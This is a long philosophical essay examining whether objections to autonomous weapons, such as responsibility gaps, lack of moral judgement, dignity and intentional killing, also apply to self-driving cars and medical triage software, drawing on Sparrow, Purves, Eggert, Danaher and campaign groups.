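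- The machine can't be punished unless it can suffer. If it could suffer in the way that punishment requires, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would no longer spare anyone.

Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe this even to our enemies, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he rejects a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

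The same candidates for blame appear when a driverless car kills a pedestrian. Punishing the car would be pointless, the manufacturer may have tested it thoroughly, and the owner may have been asleep in the back seat. Dombrovszki observes that philosophers who write about cars disagree about whether the manufacturer or the owner should be responsible, but seem to hope for an answer. In the debate about weapons, he says, philosophers usually treat the lack of an answer as a decisive objection.

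Sparrow could reply that his condition is a rule of war, so it doesn't apply to traffic. But the pedestrian's family also wants to know who is responsible and why. If a soldier's family has a stronger claim to an answer because armies kill on purpose, then the objection depends on the wrong of intentional killing, and the responsibility gap alone doesn't distinguish weapons from self-driving cars.

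His argument also covers fewer weapons than people may suppose. In 2007 he thought that existing autonomous weapons were still like other long-range weapons that can go astray, and that the gap in responsibility would open as machines became more independent. On that view, a commander is still responsible for a drone that simply homes in on radar signals.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Sparrow compares future weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to control fully but too immature to bear responsibility. Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that this comparison counts against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, abducted children and made them kill. Nobody doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for those killings. Even when a task is legitimate, giving it to someone who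 isn't competent is negligent, as when a parent hands a learner the car keys and stays at home. Simpson and Müller conclude that those who deploy a nearly autonomous robot are responsible for its unjust killings in the same way.

They do accept a different gap, which concerns blame. Engineers build a bridge to withstand particular loads and weather. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, there may be nobody to blame, because making every bridge that strong would waste money that could do more good elsewhere. Similarly, a company may be justified in selling a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate, even if it owes those patients compensation.

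Simpson and Müller apply the same scheme to robots in war. Regulators decide how reliable the robot must be, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the deaths that result. If everyone does their part and the robot still kills a civilian, there may be nobody to blame, as with the bridge. This supports Dombrovszki's parity claim better than his own discussion does, because he leaves open whether the responsibility gap exists.

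But the scheme depends on institutions that are much weaker in war. Matthias mentions that societies use insurance and taxation to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. After a fatal crash, investigators can usually examine the car, and the family may have a court or an insurer to turn to. If an enemy drone destroys a family's house, the family may have neither, and perhaps only the army that launched the drone can examine its records.

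Defenders of the weapons point to the military hierarchy. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can settle who is responsible. Erich Riesen, in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA), welcomes a shift of responsibility from young soldiers to commanders, companies and governments. He also thinks it better for many people to carry a little guilt than for one to carry a lot, just as a hundred mild pains are better than one agony. Sharing guilt benefits the people who share it, but may also make them less careful. Riesen concedes that this could happen to human drone pilots, but says it cannot affect how an autonomous weapon behaves. It could still affect how thoroughly a company tests the weapon and how readily a commander launches it.

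War victims lack the courts and insurance that traffic victims can turn to. This is a real difference, but the bombed family would be in much the same position if a human pilot had dropped the bomb. A critic of autonomous weapons has to show that using a machine makes matters worse, perhaps because a military court could try a pilot. Even then, the objection depends on circumstances that can change, and a state could partly meet it by setting up an independent compensation fund before it used the weapons.

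### Fewer deaths or someone to answer for them

The philosopher Linda Eggert separates punishment from compensation, which removes part of the worry about the gap. Punishment is fair only if someone is to blame, but blameless people can owe compensation, for instance because they caused the harm, benefited from the machine, or belong to the community that used it. We already accept something similar when others make amends to a victim after the wrongdoer has died. So a taxi company could owe money to an injured cyclist, and a state could owe money to a bombed village, even if nobody did anything wrong.

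Eggert doesn't think this settles the matter. She holds that putting wrongs right is valuable in itself, and that it is better when the duty to do so falls on someone responsible for the wrong. This value can conflict with reducing harm. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people, with a guilty driver to punish each time, and self-driving cars would kill 40, with nobody to blame. Keeping the human drivers so that there is someone to blame would mean accepting 60 extra deaths. Eggert says such a preference would seem fetishistic, since wrongs matter because of the people who suffer them.

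She leaves open how much accountability should count when the numbers are closer, and suggests that it may count more in some cases than others. But anyone who chooses the cars in this example has given up the view that a responsibility gap is always decisive. If autonomous weapons would reduce civilian deaths from 100 to 40, that person needs a reason to give accountability more weight in war than on the road.

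Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, as he uses the term, moral duties conflict, and fulfilling one doesn't cancel the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose well and still feel that she has failed the other. If she handed the decision to a colleague, the colleague would bear the distress instead, but a machine, at least for now, would feel none. Danaher argues that if people let a machine choose and accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome, they avoid both the distress and the unfair blame. He limits this to tragic choices and reliable machines, and warns that people who delegate too much may become worse at moral decisions.

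Danaher considers the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's objection that people remain responsible for decisions they delegate. In Di Nucci's view, hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies, in part, that nobody should be blamed for a truly tragic choice. But then the machine removes no deserved blame and only makes it easier for people to stop blaming themselves and each other, which they could also try to do without a machine.

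Responsibility also includes explaining decisions as well as taking blame for them. A patient who is refused a liver can reasonably ask why, and the people who chose the allocation formula can explain it without having done anything wrong. Danaher is prepared to use opaque systems for some tragic choices, which would make such explanations much harder to give.

Danaher's argument doesn't in itself favour hospital software over weapons, because war involves tragic choices too. An officer may be able to stop an attack on a town only by bombing a house with a family inside. Bombing surrendering soldiers is simply a crime, and nothing justifies a responsibility gap that leaves it unpunished. So whether a choice is tragic doesn't depend on whether a hospital or an army makes it. But an officer who wants an attack to go ahead is probably more tempted than hospital staff to call a choice tragic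 in order to escape blame. Danaher accepts that people may abuse his argument in this way, and wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice.

### Unwilling victims and easier wars

Most pedestrians never agreed to face driverless cars, just as villagers in a war zone never agreed to face autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller compare the villagers with pedestrians when cars were new. They imagine the world of *The Wind in the Willows* if only toads could drive, so that the rats, moles and badgers would face a new danger and get nothing in return. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons need not be like that, because villagers would benefit from robots that killed fewer of them than human soldiers would.

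That comparison assumes that the war will happen anyway. If the weapons make wars more likely, villagers could be worse off even though each attack is more accurate. Critics often raise this possibility, since leaders may be more willing to fight when they expect to win and to lose few soldiers. Cars don't make wars more likely, so Dombrovszki answers this objection differently from the others, by comparing autonomous weapons with gunpowder, steamships and nuclear weapons, which also gave some armies a temporary advantage. He says that anyone who opposes autonomous weapons for this reason should oppose all new military technology except medical technology. Riesen makes a similar point about anything that makes fighting safer, including drones with human pilots.

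This reply does not apply to self-driving cars. Someone who rejects autonomous weapons because they make war easier has no reason to reject driverless taxis, so this objection is an exception to Dombrovszki's claim that nearly all of them apply to cars. The reply is more of a problem for someone who welcomes missile defences, since a state that can shoot down its enemy's missiles has less to fear from attacking first. But they don't have to oppose every military invention. They can oppose those that make war much more likely, and, as Riesen says, how far autonomous weapons do so is an empirical question.

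### What parity can establish

Dombrovszki's evidence of a double standard comes from comparing two bodies of writing. This has the same problem as comparing two opinion polls, because the philosophers who reject the weapons may not be the ones who are hopeful about the cars. The charge applies only to someone who thinks the gap, or the chance of a malfunction, is enough by itself to condemn the weapon, but who accepts the car despite the same fault.

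The charge of a double standard doesn't apply so easily to someone who thinks that the faults are worse in weapons and add up, even if none is decisive alone. Enemies deceive the machine, victims have no court to go to, and wars may become easier to start, which could cancel out any gain in accuracy. Cars may have some of each fault but less of it, and a person can reasonably set a limit that cars stay within and weapons exceed.

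Dombrovszki assumes that the war is just and that people generally follow the rules. He defends this by noting that a ban on autonomous weapons would also depend on states obeying it. Some governments have used nerve agents despite the ban on them, and nobody concludes that the ban was a mistake. But a decision to permit a technology should account for how people are likely to use it, and a brutal government can do far more harm with autonomous weapons than with driverless taxis.

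When an objection applies equally to autonomous weapons and to technologies we accept, such as self-driving cars, it gives no special reason to reject the weapons. That doesn't make the weapons acceptable, and Dombrovszki says he isn't arguing for them. They might still be wrong because no machine should make such decisions in any field, or because they differ from cars in some important way, such as being meant to kill. Dombrovszki considers the argument about killing and finds it unpersuasive.

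## The case that no machine should decide who lives or dies

A critic of autonomous weapons can accept the parity argument and reject self-driving cars too. If both share a serious fault, it is consistent to refuse both, along with any hospital software that decides who gets a liver. Few people campaign for this, but some well-known statements imply it. In September 2025 the UN Secretary-General told the Security Council that "humans must always retain authority over life-and-death decisions", a statement that makes no exception for roads or hospitals. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, quoted this warning to the General Assembly a month later.

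### A soldier without a conscience

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) look for an objection that would hold however much the technology improved. They begin with what moral judgement requires, without choosing between several accounts. It may require the ability to adjust principles and verdicts on particular cases until they fit together, the ability to see certain facts as moral considerations, moral imagination, or experiences that feel a certain way, as guilt does. They think machines have none of these.

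One of their arguments is that a computer follows instructions, so it could reproduce moral judgement only if someone could write that judgement down as a complete set of rules. Many philosophers doubt that anyone could. John McDowell argued that, however subtle the rules, applying them mechanically would in some cases strike us as wrong. A rule to shoot anyone who approaches with a rifle would make a machine shoot a boy who was coming to hand in his father's rifle.

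This argument is much weaker now that engineers train machines on examples. A language model can explain what is special about the boy with the rifle even though nobody wrote a rule about him. It may get the next case wrong, but that objection would no longer apply if models became reliable enough.

Their other argument is that even if a machine made exactly the choices a good soldier would, it would not make them for the right reasons, because acting for a reason requires some attitude towards it. On T. M. Scanlon's account, the agent must have something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of the act, while on Mark Schroeder's, the fact must strike the agent as important. Purves and colleagues hold that AI is capable of neither.

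Purves and colleagues imagine a sociopath whose country is invaded. He isn't a sadist, but he doesn't see other people's suffering as a reason to hold back. He joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers while obeying every rule about sparing civilians. If sending him to war troubles us, they argue, sending a machine should too. Real armies do let in some sociopaths by mistake, but Purves and colleagues reply that deploying large numbers of them as policy would be much worse, and that buying autonomous weapons is more like that policy than like the mistake.

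Dombrovszki answers that the resemblance is deliberate, since armies want machines that follow orders precisely. He also thinks it may be enough for commanders to have the right intentions, because the chain of command makes them responsible for what their soldiers do. Purves and colleagues disagree, arguing that we still care about a police officer's motives when she acts in her official role.

We do, but partly because her motives help predict what she will do next. An indifferent soldier might stop sparing civilians once nobody was watching. The example assumes that he keeps to the rules, but we may be uneasy because we don't quite believe it. If so, the example is weaker evidence against a machine whose behaviour engineers could test thoroughly. Ordinary soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either, and some kill out of revenge, which a machine cannot do.

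If the argument succeeds, it seems to apply to self-driving cars too. Purves and colleagues reply that cars are not built to kill and would make lethal decisions only rarely. Rarity doesn't help much, because a wrong act is still wrong when it happens rarely. They also want a high bar for any AI that makes morally serious decisions, and write that "[i]t is plausible that no autonomous system could meet this bar." *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, a later paper by two of them (Jenkins and Purves 2016), counts the distribution of benefits and burdens among the moral decisions that people will hand to machines, and allocating medical care fits that description.

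But they describe a strong reason against using such machines, which other reasons can outweigh, so they don't support an absolute ban. They also don't object to machines as such. They suggest that if an AI did become an excellent moral agent, we might have to hand over all our moral decisions to it.

### Wanting to do the right thing

Eggert argues that a machine that behaved as though it had moral duties would still lack what she calls *moral receptiveness*. People with this capacity can perceive the moral features of a situation and reason about how they bear on each other, even when the situation is new. They also care about getting the answer right, and worry that they might not. Eggert uses Mahi Hardalupas's "moral room", which adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's version, someone in a room who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following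 a rulebook. In the moral version, the person looks up the right answer to each moral problem. The answers may be faultless, but the person doesn't need moral receptiveness to look them up.

On her view, some decisions should be difficult. Someone who can save five people only by letting a sixth die should feel the loss of the sixth, even if the choice is correct. Danaher would let a machine spare people that distress. *Make Them Rare or Make Them Care* (2023) treats a similar change as a reason to object to autonomous weapons. It imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a military target and kills five civilians as a side effect. It argues that such weapons end "moral cost-sharing", because the machine has no moral agency and so cannot bear any of the moral cost.

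Eggert argues that we have a basic duty to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents who can want to do the right thing. For the same reason, she says, we wouldn't appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge, and parents must raise children who can take responsibility. Plenty of humans lack this ability too, but she thinks this only means we shouldn't trust every human with such decisions.

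Being run over by a driverless car doesn't seem to be mere bad luck, like being struck by lightning. Yet a machine has no duties, so it is hard to see how it could violate anyone's rights. If Eggert is right that the duty falls on the people who delegate the decision, those people may have wronged the victim.

Her conclusion would not bar machines from every life-and-death decision. Moral receptiveness may be decisive in criminal sentencing and irrelevant to sorting recycling, and she leaves open where else it matters. She suggests that it matters most in judgements about justice and when someone must sacrifice innocent people's rights. Those cases might include a car choosing which of two pedestrians to hit, but probably not a car keeping its distance from the van in front.

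The comparison with a judge also fits some machines better than others. A defendant needs someone who will listen and might be persuaded. It is less clear why a cyclist is owed a human driver who cares about her if a self-driving car is half as likely to hit her.

### The right not to be killed by a machine

According to the *dignity argument*, we owe it to anyone we kill that a human being first recognises them as human and judges that their death is justified. A machine only matches sensor readings to a profile, so the person it kills is wronged even if they were a lawful target and a careful soldier would also have fired. The philosopher Peter Asaro developed a version of this argument in 2012. The following year Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful executions, warned the Human Rights Council about autonomous weapons.

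Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds that machines cannot respect the value of a life because they are not living beings. The campaign group accepts that soldiers and police officers also violate people's rights, sometimes terribly, but replies that people can and do respect rights every day, and can understand and face the consequences when they fail. It argues that a machine can do neither.

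Supporters of the argument disagree about how far it extends. Heyns called the new kind of killing "death by algorithm". An essay published by Closer to Truth quotes him and applies its own conclusions to every field where machines without consciousness gain the power to kill conscious beings. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Asaro thinks that autonomous weapons raise very different moral and legal issues from self-driving cars.

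Long-range weapons pose a problem for this argument. An artillery crew fires at map coordinates without seeing the men in the trench. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it matters much whether a machine or a human kills a soldier. A commander sending an autonomous weapon to a trench can know that men will be there and judge the attack justified, just as an officer ordering shelling can. If that judgement is what makes shelling acceptable, it could make the autonomous attack acceptable too.

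The argument is stronger in police work, where an officer usually deals with a particular person. A suspect can explain himself or put down a weapon, and the officer may be able to calm him. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could handle such encounters well enough to make lethal force a last resort. That objection depends on how capable machines are, but the suspect's claim to a hearing may not.

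### From weapons to welfare

Stop Killer Robots began with weapons, but its central idea, *digital dehumanisation*, is now much broader. The campaign's website defines it, without mentioning weapons, as a process that reduces people to data, which someone then uses to make decisions or take actions that harm their lives.

Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* says the campaign has expanded its work to include AI that helps armed forces choose targets. The campaign opposes autonomous killing in "warfare, policing, border control and other circumstances". The report describes a "pipeline of harm", which starts when someone collects personal data without informed consent and can end with a weapon attacking the person described. The campaign therefore wants people who work on civilian or military AI to stop treating the two as separate subjects.

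Human Rights Watch, one of the campaign's founders, applies its objections directly to police robots. It fears, for instance, that a machine could not tell a peaceful protester from a violent one, and that the threat of such machines would deter people from protesting. It connects its objections less directly to welfare. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) mentions its research on AI in public services, law enforcement, migration and employment, but not health, and the recommendations concern armed force.

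The definition of digital dehumanisation seems to cover hospitals. A liver transplant score reduces a patient to a few blood test results, and a patient with a low score can die without a transplant. Campaigners could accept this and oppose the score. They could also say that reducing people to data is wrong only when someone uses the data to attack or control them, but then their objection depends partly on the use of force, which hospital software doesn't involve.

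The campaign's wording varies. In one statement, Stop Killer Robots rejects weapons and other military tools that treat the people they kill as mere data. The next sentence, "States must outlaw machines making life or death decisions", would, if read literally, also cover self-driving taxis and perhaps automated liver transplant lists. The UN and the Red Cross worded their joint appeal of August 2026 more carefully. It named "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as the moral red line and did not ask for a blanket ban on autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2026).

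### Airbags, defibrillators and fixed formulas

An airbag inflates in a crash without anyone's approval. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock, often before an ambulance could arrive. Both make life-and-death decisions in the broad sense of "decide", and a principle that forbade such devices would be absurd.

Defenders of the principle can say that these devices make no *moral* judgement. Whether the heart is beating dangerously is a medical question, and people rarely dispute what should happen next. Purves and colleagues draw a similar line between two kinds of landmine. They argue that a mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would be choosing whom to kill, and doing so without the right reasons. This objection doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, which makes no choice. They accept this awkward result, but add that the mine that chooses would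 still be better in one important respect, because it would spare civilians.

A fixed triage formula is harder to classify. How to weigh urgency against the chance that a treatment will work is a moral question, but a committee answered it when it chose the weights, and the software only calculates the result. If that makes the ranking a human decision, the principle permits the formula. It may also permit a car whose engineers chose how much room to give cyclists, and a weapon whose commander limited it to enemy soldiers in one valley. The principle would then allow many of the machines it seemed to forbid.

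One reply is that people who write a rule have not judged the cases it will later cover. The committee behind a liver formula never met the patient whose blood tests are misleading, so a doctor should be able to make an exception. Another is that when software learns its weights from past cases, a committee may never have judged those weights. Both replies are reasonable, and together they suggest a narrower principle, that a machine may apply a moral rule in life-and-death cases only if people chose the rule, understand it and can set it aside when it doesn't fit. A liver formula that doctors can override could meet this standard, but a self-driving car in an emergency would not, because nobody has time to set the rule aside.

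### The cost in lives

Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and self-driving cars would kill 900. Refusing the cars would mean 100 more deaths a year. If the cars improved until they would kill only 200, refusing them would mean 800 more deaths a year, but an absolute principle that no machine should decide who lives or dies would still require it.

Purves and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing the number of lives saved to outweigh their objection. They distinguish factual mistakes, such as taking a spade for a rifle, from practical mistakes, such as firing too late, and from moral mistakes, which someone can make while knowing all the facts. They accept that machines may make fewer factual and practical mistakes. Their objection is about moral judgement, and they don't say how many lives would have to be saved to outweigh it. But if saving enough lives can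 outweigh the objection, it doesn't show that machines should never decide who lives or dies, whether in weapons or in cars.

An absolutist may answer that some acts are wrong even when they save more lives, such as killing one healthy patient to give the organs to five others. The comparison with cars is weak, because the surgeon's victim dies so that other people can live, while a ban on self-driving cars would put most road users in more danger to protect those same people from an undignified death. Many human drivers who kill someone were drunk, tired or looking at a phone and never made a decision about the victim, so the ban would preserve very little human judgement in those cases.

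A more practical answer is to keep a human in charge and have the machine help. Software can warn a drowsy driver or alert a soldier that a building is a school. This would save some of the lives without handing over the decision, though it works less well when a person has no time to respond. Opponents can also question whether the machines would save as many lives as promised. Human Rights Watch says that armies are putting AI into use before anyone can reliably and independently test it. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it depends on the current state of testing and is weaker where a machine already has a long safety record.

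### When a human approves the machine's advice

If the principle requires a human decision, it matters whether clicking "approve" counts as one. Human Rights Watch thinks it often doesn't. In a 2026 briefing, the group warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong. Operators may also be unable to see how the machine reached its answer, or have too little time to check it. British forces have tried out a targeting system, Project ASGARD, whose promoters said it cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system until there are adequate rules, even where a human approves each strike.

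The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026) also argues that time pressure and automation bias undermine nominal human oversight. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* reports a joint statement in which many organisations, including Amnesty International, warn that a "human in the loop" may become a formality if AI produces targets too quickly for anyone to review them properly.

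By this standard, a tired doctor who accepts a computer's ranking without reading it hasn't made the decision either, so a law that requires a doctor to decide may only ensure that a doctor signs off. To decide, the doctor needs enough time and information to disagree with the computer, and must sometimes do so.

Real review can also make results worse. If the software is right more often than the doctor, a doctor who overrules it whenever she disagrees will probably add more errors than she removes. She is more useful when she knows something the software doesn't, for example that the patient no longer wants the operation. Someone who insists on a human decision in every case has to either accept the extra errors or let the software decide the cases where the doctor has no such knowledge.

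Even careful human review may not answer the dignity argument. An officer who studies a heat image for ten minutes before approving a strike still sees only data about the person he is about to kill. A clerk who refuses someone's benefits on the basis of a paper form also reduces that person to data, without using a computer. If reducing people to data is what makes these decisions wrong, putting a human in charge will not be enough to prevent it, because humans can do it too.

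## The case that intentional killing sets weapons apart

Someone can reject autonomous weapons and still accept self-driving cars and medical AI on the principle that nobody may use a machine to choose people and kill them. An autonomous weapon does this when it works perfectly, while a self-driving car that works perfectly delivers its passengers without hurting anyone. Hospital software that ranks patients for liver transplants isn't meant to kill anyone either. A patient near the bottom of the list may die, but nobody at the hospital is aiming at that death, and everyone would be pleased if the patient recovered without a transplant.

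This principle doesn't rule out self-driving cars, so it avoids the extra traffic deaths that come with refusing machines in every field. But most people who hold it aren't pacifists and accept that soldiers may shoot enemy soldiers, so they have to explain how an autonomous weapon differs from a rifle as well as from a car.

### Purpose and frequency

Purves and colleagues distinguish self-driving cars from autonomous weapons because cars aren't built to kill and would make lethal decisions only rarely, while weapons would make them continually.

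In reply to the point about frequency, Dombrovszki argues that combatants are legitimate targets, so only accidental civilian deaths should count against the weapon. He admits that the weapon is still worse than the car by this measure, but thinks the difference is slight. He adds that Purves and colleagues would need to say how many lethal decisions a machine may make before it becomes unacceptable.

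He is too quick to leave combatants out of the count. Purves and colleagues object to a machine killing anyone without moral reasons, and the sociopath in their example obeys every rule about sparing civilians. By leaving combatants out, he assumes that this objection is mistaken. But he is right that frequency sets no clear limit, and cars may not even make lethal decisions less often than weapons. A fleet of a million self-driving cars might face a lethal emergency every week, while a small army might launch its only autonomous weapon once in ten years. The cars would make far more lethal decisions than the weapon, yet people who objected to the weapon would hardly change their minds.

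Dombrovszki takes the point about purpose more seriously, and suspects that hostility to autonomous weapons really comes from a dislike of things made to kill. He replies that a state defending itself in a just war may use weapons regardless of their technology, and that in an unjust war it makes no difference whether the aggressor uses guns or robots. He also says that the purpose of using autonomous weapons in a just war is to protect innocent people and reach peace sooner with fewer losses.

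That last reply leaves out the difference between an end and a means. A commander's ultimate aim may be peace, but if the plan is to achieve it by killing enemy soldiers, the commander intends their deaths as a means. When a self-driving taxi kills a pedestrian, the death does not help the company get its passengers home. So the weapon and the car differ in purpose, even when both ultimately serve to protect people.

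In a footnote, Dombrovszki lists exceptions to the claim that a just war permits any technology. They include landmines, blinding lasers and expanding bullets. An army may be entitled to kill an enemy soldier but not to use one of these weapons to do it. A critic can therefore accept that soldiers are lawful targets and still argue that autonomous weapons belong on the same list.

### Respect between enemies

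Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argues that intentional killing sets weapons apart. He concedes that machines might one day identify military targets better than people can in some settings with few civilians, such as submarine warfare. An objection based on mistakes might then fail, so he looks for one based on what enemies owe each other.

Sparrow starts from Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972). Nagel held that whatever we do to a person intentionally "must be aimed at him as a subject", and that the person should be able to recognise this. A soldier who shoots an enemy gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing, and the gunner could understand why he is the target. But if the soldier kills the gunner's children to break the gunner's spirit, he isn't responding to anything about the children. Sparrow concludes that even in war, attackers must have an *interpersonal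 relationship* with their targets, in which they acknowledge what makes those people legitimate targets. He suggests that when a machine selects the target, there is a sense in which nobody decides whether that person should live or die, so the relationship is missing.

Sparrow sees a difficulty with this. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship is between the target and the officer who launched it. The officer doesn't know exactly whom the robot will kill, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't either. Landmines are an even closer comparison, because when soldiers lay a mine, it isn't yet settled who will step on it. If a relationship of respect is possible with these weapons, it is hard to see why it would be impossible with a robot. Sparrow adds that the comparison might instead make people more uncomfortable with mines.

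His second argument works even if the robot is only a tool. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, although the dead man feels nothing. It is wrong because it expresses disrespect for his humanity, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on convention. Sparrow thinks most people already believe that sending a robot to kill someone expresses a similar disrespect. If so, the officer who launches the robot does have a relationship with the people it kills, but a disrespectful one. He concludes that a treaty should ban autonomous weapons as *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. He admits that relying on convention makes his case weaker than critics might like.

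Public opinion gives this argument mixed support. The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues found strong agreement with a rule against machines making life-and-death decisions, but little sign that people apply it strictly, even to weapons. The convention against mutilating corpses seems much firmer. Attitudes may also soften as people get used to the weapons, in which case an objection that sounds like one of principle would turn out to depend on how unfamiliar the weapons are.

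The argument from convention doesn't depend on intention either. If people came to see being killed by a driverless car as an insult to the victim, the same argument would apply to the car. Even a firm convention can matter less than saving lives. An army should respect its enemy's customs for burying the dead, but few people would want it to let villagers die to do so.

### Cruise missiles, artillery and napalm

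In their reply to Sparrow, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), Jenkins and Purves argue that using autonomous weapons is not meaningfully more disrespectful than using weapons people already accept, such as cruise missiles and artillery. The technical difference can also be small. Sparrow told Ethics & International Affairs in an interview that some cruise missiles already have a limited ability to select targets from a list.

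Jenkins and Purves also argue that if an army may send soldiers to do a job, and robots would do it with fewer civilian deaths, sending the robots seems compatible with respect. Sparrow objects that respect for the civilians doesn't amount to respect for the soldiers under attack. Skerker and colleagues, who include both Jenkins and Purves, point out that those soldiers might benefit too, because a robot that reliably recognised surrender would give them more assurance that they could give up and live.

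Skerker and colleagues also question whether robots belong with weapons that are evil in themselves. They think napalm and poison gas belong in that category because they cause gratuitous suffering, whereas a robot can fire an ordinary missile. But in his rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow had already argued that suffering doesn't explain the category very well, because weapons outside it cause terrible suffering too. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* also defends Sparrow's approach. It accepts that robots kill people in much the same ways as soldiers do, but argues that the wrong lies in failing to show the respect that moral agents owe each other.

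Sparrow has a further reply to the argument about civilian deaths. Suppose that troops negligently kill two civilians for every ten combatants. They can't excuse themselves by saying that other troops kill three. He says we can demand that soldiers never kill civilians negligently, because they are free not to. Jenkins and Purves answer that our inability to demand this of a machine matters only if it leaves nobody responsible for what the machine does. Whether launching the robot would be negligent at all also depends partly on the alternatives. If the only alternative is to send soldiers who would kill more civilians, launching the robot may be the careful choice.

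Even Sparrow accepts that the wrong could be outweighed. In a note to the rejoinder, he says that only the most hardline philosophers would refuse to use an evil weapon no matter how many lives were at stake. He still claims that using such a weapon is a moral tragedy even when it saves lives.

### Whose intention counts

If the objection concerns killing on purpose, somebody must have the purpose. The candidates are the machine, its programmers and the commander.

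A weapon has an objective in the sense that its engineers program or train it to treat some results as successes. A chess program has an objective in the same sense, but few people would say it wants to win. If a machine could really intend someone's death, and understand what it was doing, it would be much closer to a moral agent. But then Sparrow's first argument would lose force, because there would be someone to recognise the target as a person. Skerker and colleagues point out that a machine seems able to break the relationship between commander and target only if it is a full moral agent, in which case it could have such a relationship itself.

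Skerker and colleagues also discuss Michael Robillard's view that an autonomous weapon makes no real decisions. He argues that it carries out conditional orders that people programmed in advance, so its designers are responsible for the deaths. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers have a moral relationship with the people who use weapons, not with those who design them. Otherwise, they say, soldiers threatened by an aircraft could be entitled to kill a retired engineer who had worked on it 30 years earlier. A programmer also may not intend anyone to die. Dombrovszki notes that an army could put software written for self-driving cars into infantry fighting vehicles, and the programmers might never find out.

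The commander's intention is the clearest. A commander who sends a weapon into a valley to kill the soldiers there intends to kill them, while the manager of a self-driving taxi company doesn't intend to kill anyone. The commander can have this intention without knowing who the soldiers are, much as someone who leaves poisoned wine on a table intends to kill whoever drinks it.

The intention to kill separates the autonomous weapon from the self-driving taxi, but not from the rifle. A soldier who shoots an enemy intends to kill him, and so does an officer who sends riflemen into the valley. If that intention makes an attack wrong, or the enemy's liability to be killed makes it acceptable, the same should be true whether riflemen or a robot carry it out. Intention alone therefore can't explain an objection to autonomous weapons.

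A critic can reply that people may kill on purpose in some circumstances, and machines may make decisions that cost lives, but nobody may let a machine choose the victim of an intentional killing. This position is coherent, because two things that are acceptable separately can be wrong in combination. Drinking and driving are each usually acceptable, but doing them together is wrong because alcohol makes people drive badly. The critic needs a comparable explanation of why intentional killing, in particular, requires a human to choose the victim.

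### A human at the moment of killing

A cruise missile may fly for an hour, and the officer who fired it may be asleep or dead when it lands. So the proposal that an intentional killing requires a human agent at the moment it happens can't be right if taken literally. People who accept cruise missiles presumably think it is enough that the officer chose the target beforehand.

Skerker and colleagues try to explain why a person must make that choice, starting with what allows soldiers to kill each other. They argue that soldiers on each side give up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and gain a matching permission to attack them. Soldiers accept this arrangement by taking on the role, without having to say so. Skerker and colleagues compare this to the way a tourist has to obey the local police when the police act properly, even though they serve another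 country.

Skerker and colleagues then argue that people can give up such a right only to someone who is capable of having duties. Having duties requires understanding the value of human life, which people do partly because they value their own lives and know that they will die. They don't believe a robot could have this understanding, so enemy soldiers can't give it permission to target them. The commander can't pass on a permission to the robot either, just as an accountant who is allowed to read a client's documents isn't allowed to send them to another firm. The rifle is different because the soldier selects the target. An officer who fires a missile from a submarine also makes the targeting decision, and can grasp how serious it is despite the distance.

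This account has an advantage over the argument that soldiers must act for the right reasons, because it requires only that they be *able* to. A soldier who kills out of revenge could have recognised his enemy as a person, but a robot couldn't have.

But the accountant may send the documents to another firm if the client agrees. If a soldier's permission is limited in the same way, two armies could agree to let each other's commanders use robots. Skerker and colleagues would say that nobody can grant a permission to a robot. But perhaps nobody needs to, because the commander could hold the permission, much as a surgeon holds a patient's consent to an operation that a robot helps perform.

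Another difficulty for the account is deciding what kind of thing the robot is. Skerker and colleagues consider the objection that a simple weapon is just a tool, so its commander does the killing, while a weapon sophisticated enough to follow the rules of war would be a moral agent, to whom soldiers could give up their rights. They accept the point about simple weapons but argue that a sophisticated weapon could follow the rules better than soldiers do without any moral understanding, merely by making fewer factual mistakes and reacting faster. Such a weapon could take over the targeting without being advanced enough to have duties.

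That is possible, but oddly, a crude robot that often mistakes farmers for soldiers would then escape this objection, although not others, while a much more careful robot would be subject to it. It also isn't clear why a machine stops being a tool when it gets better at recognising targets.

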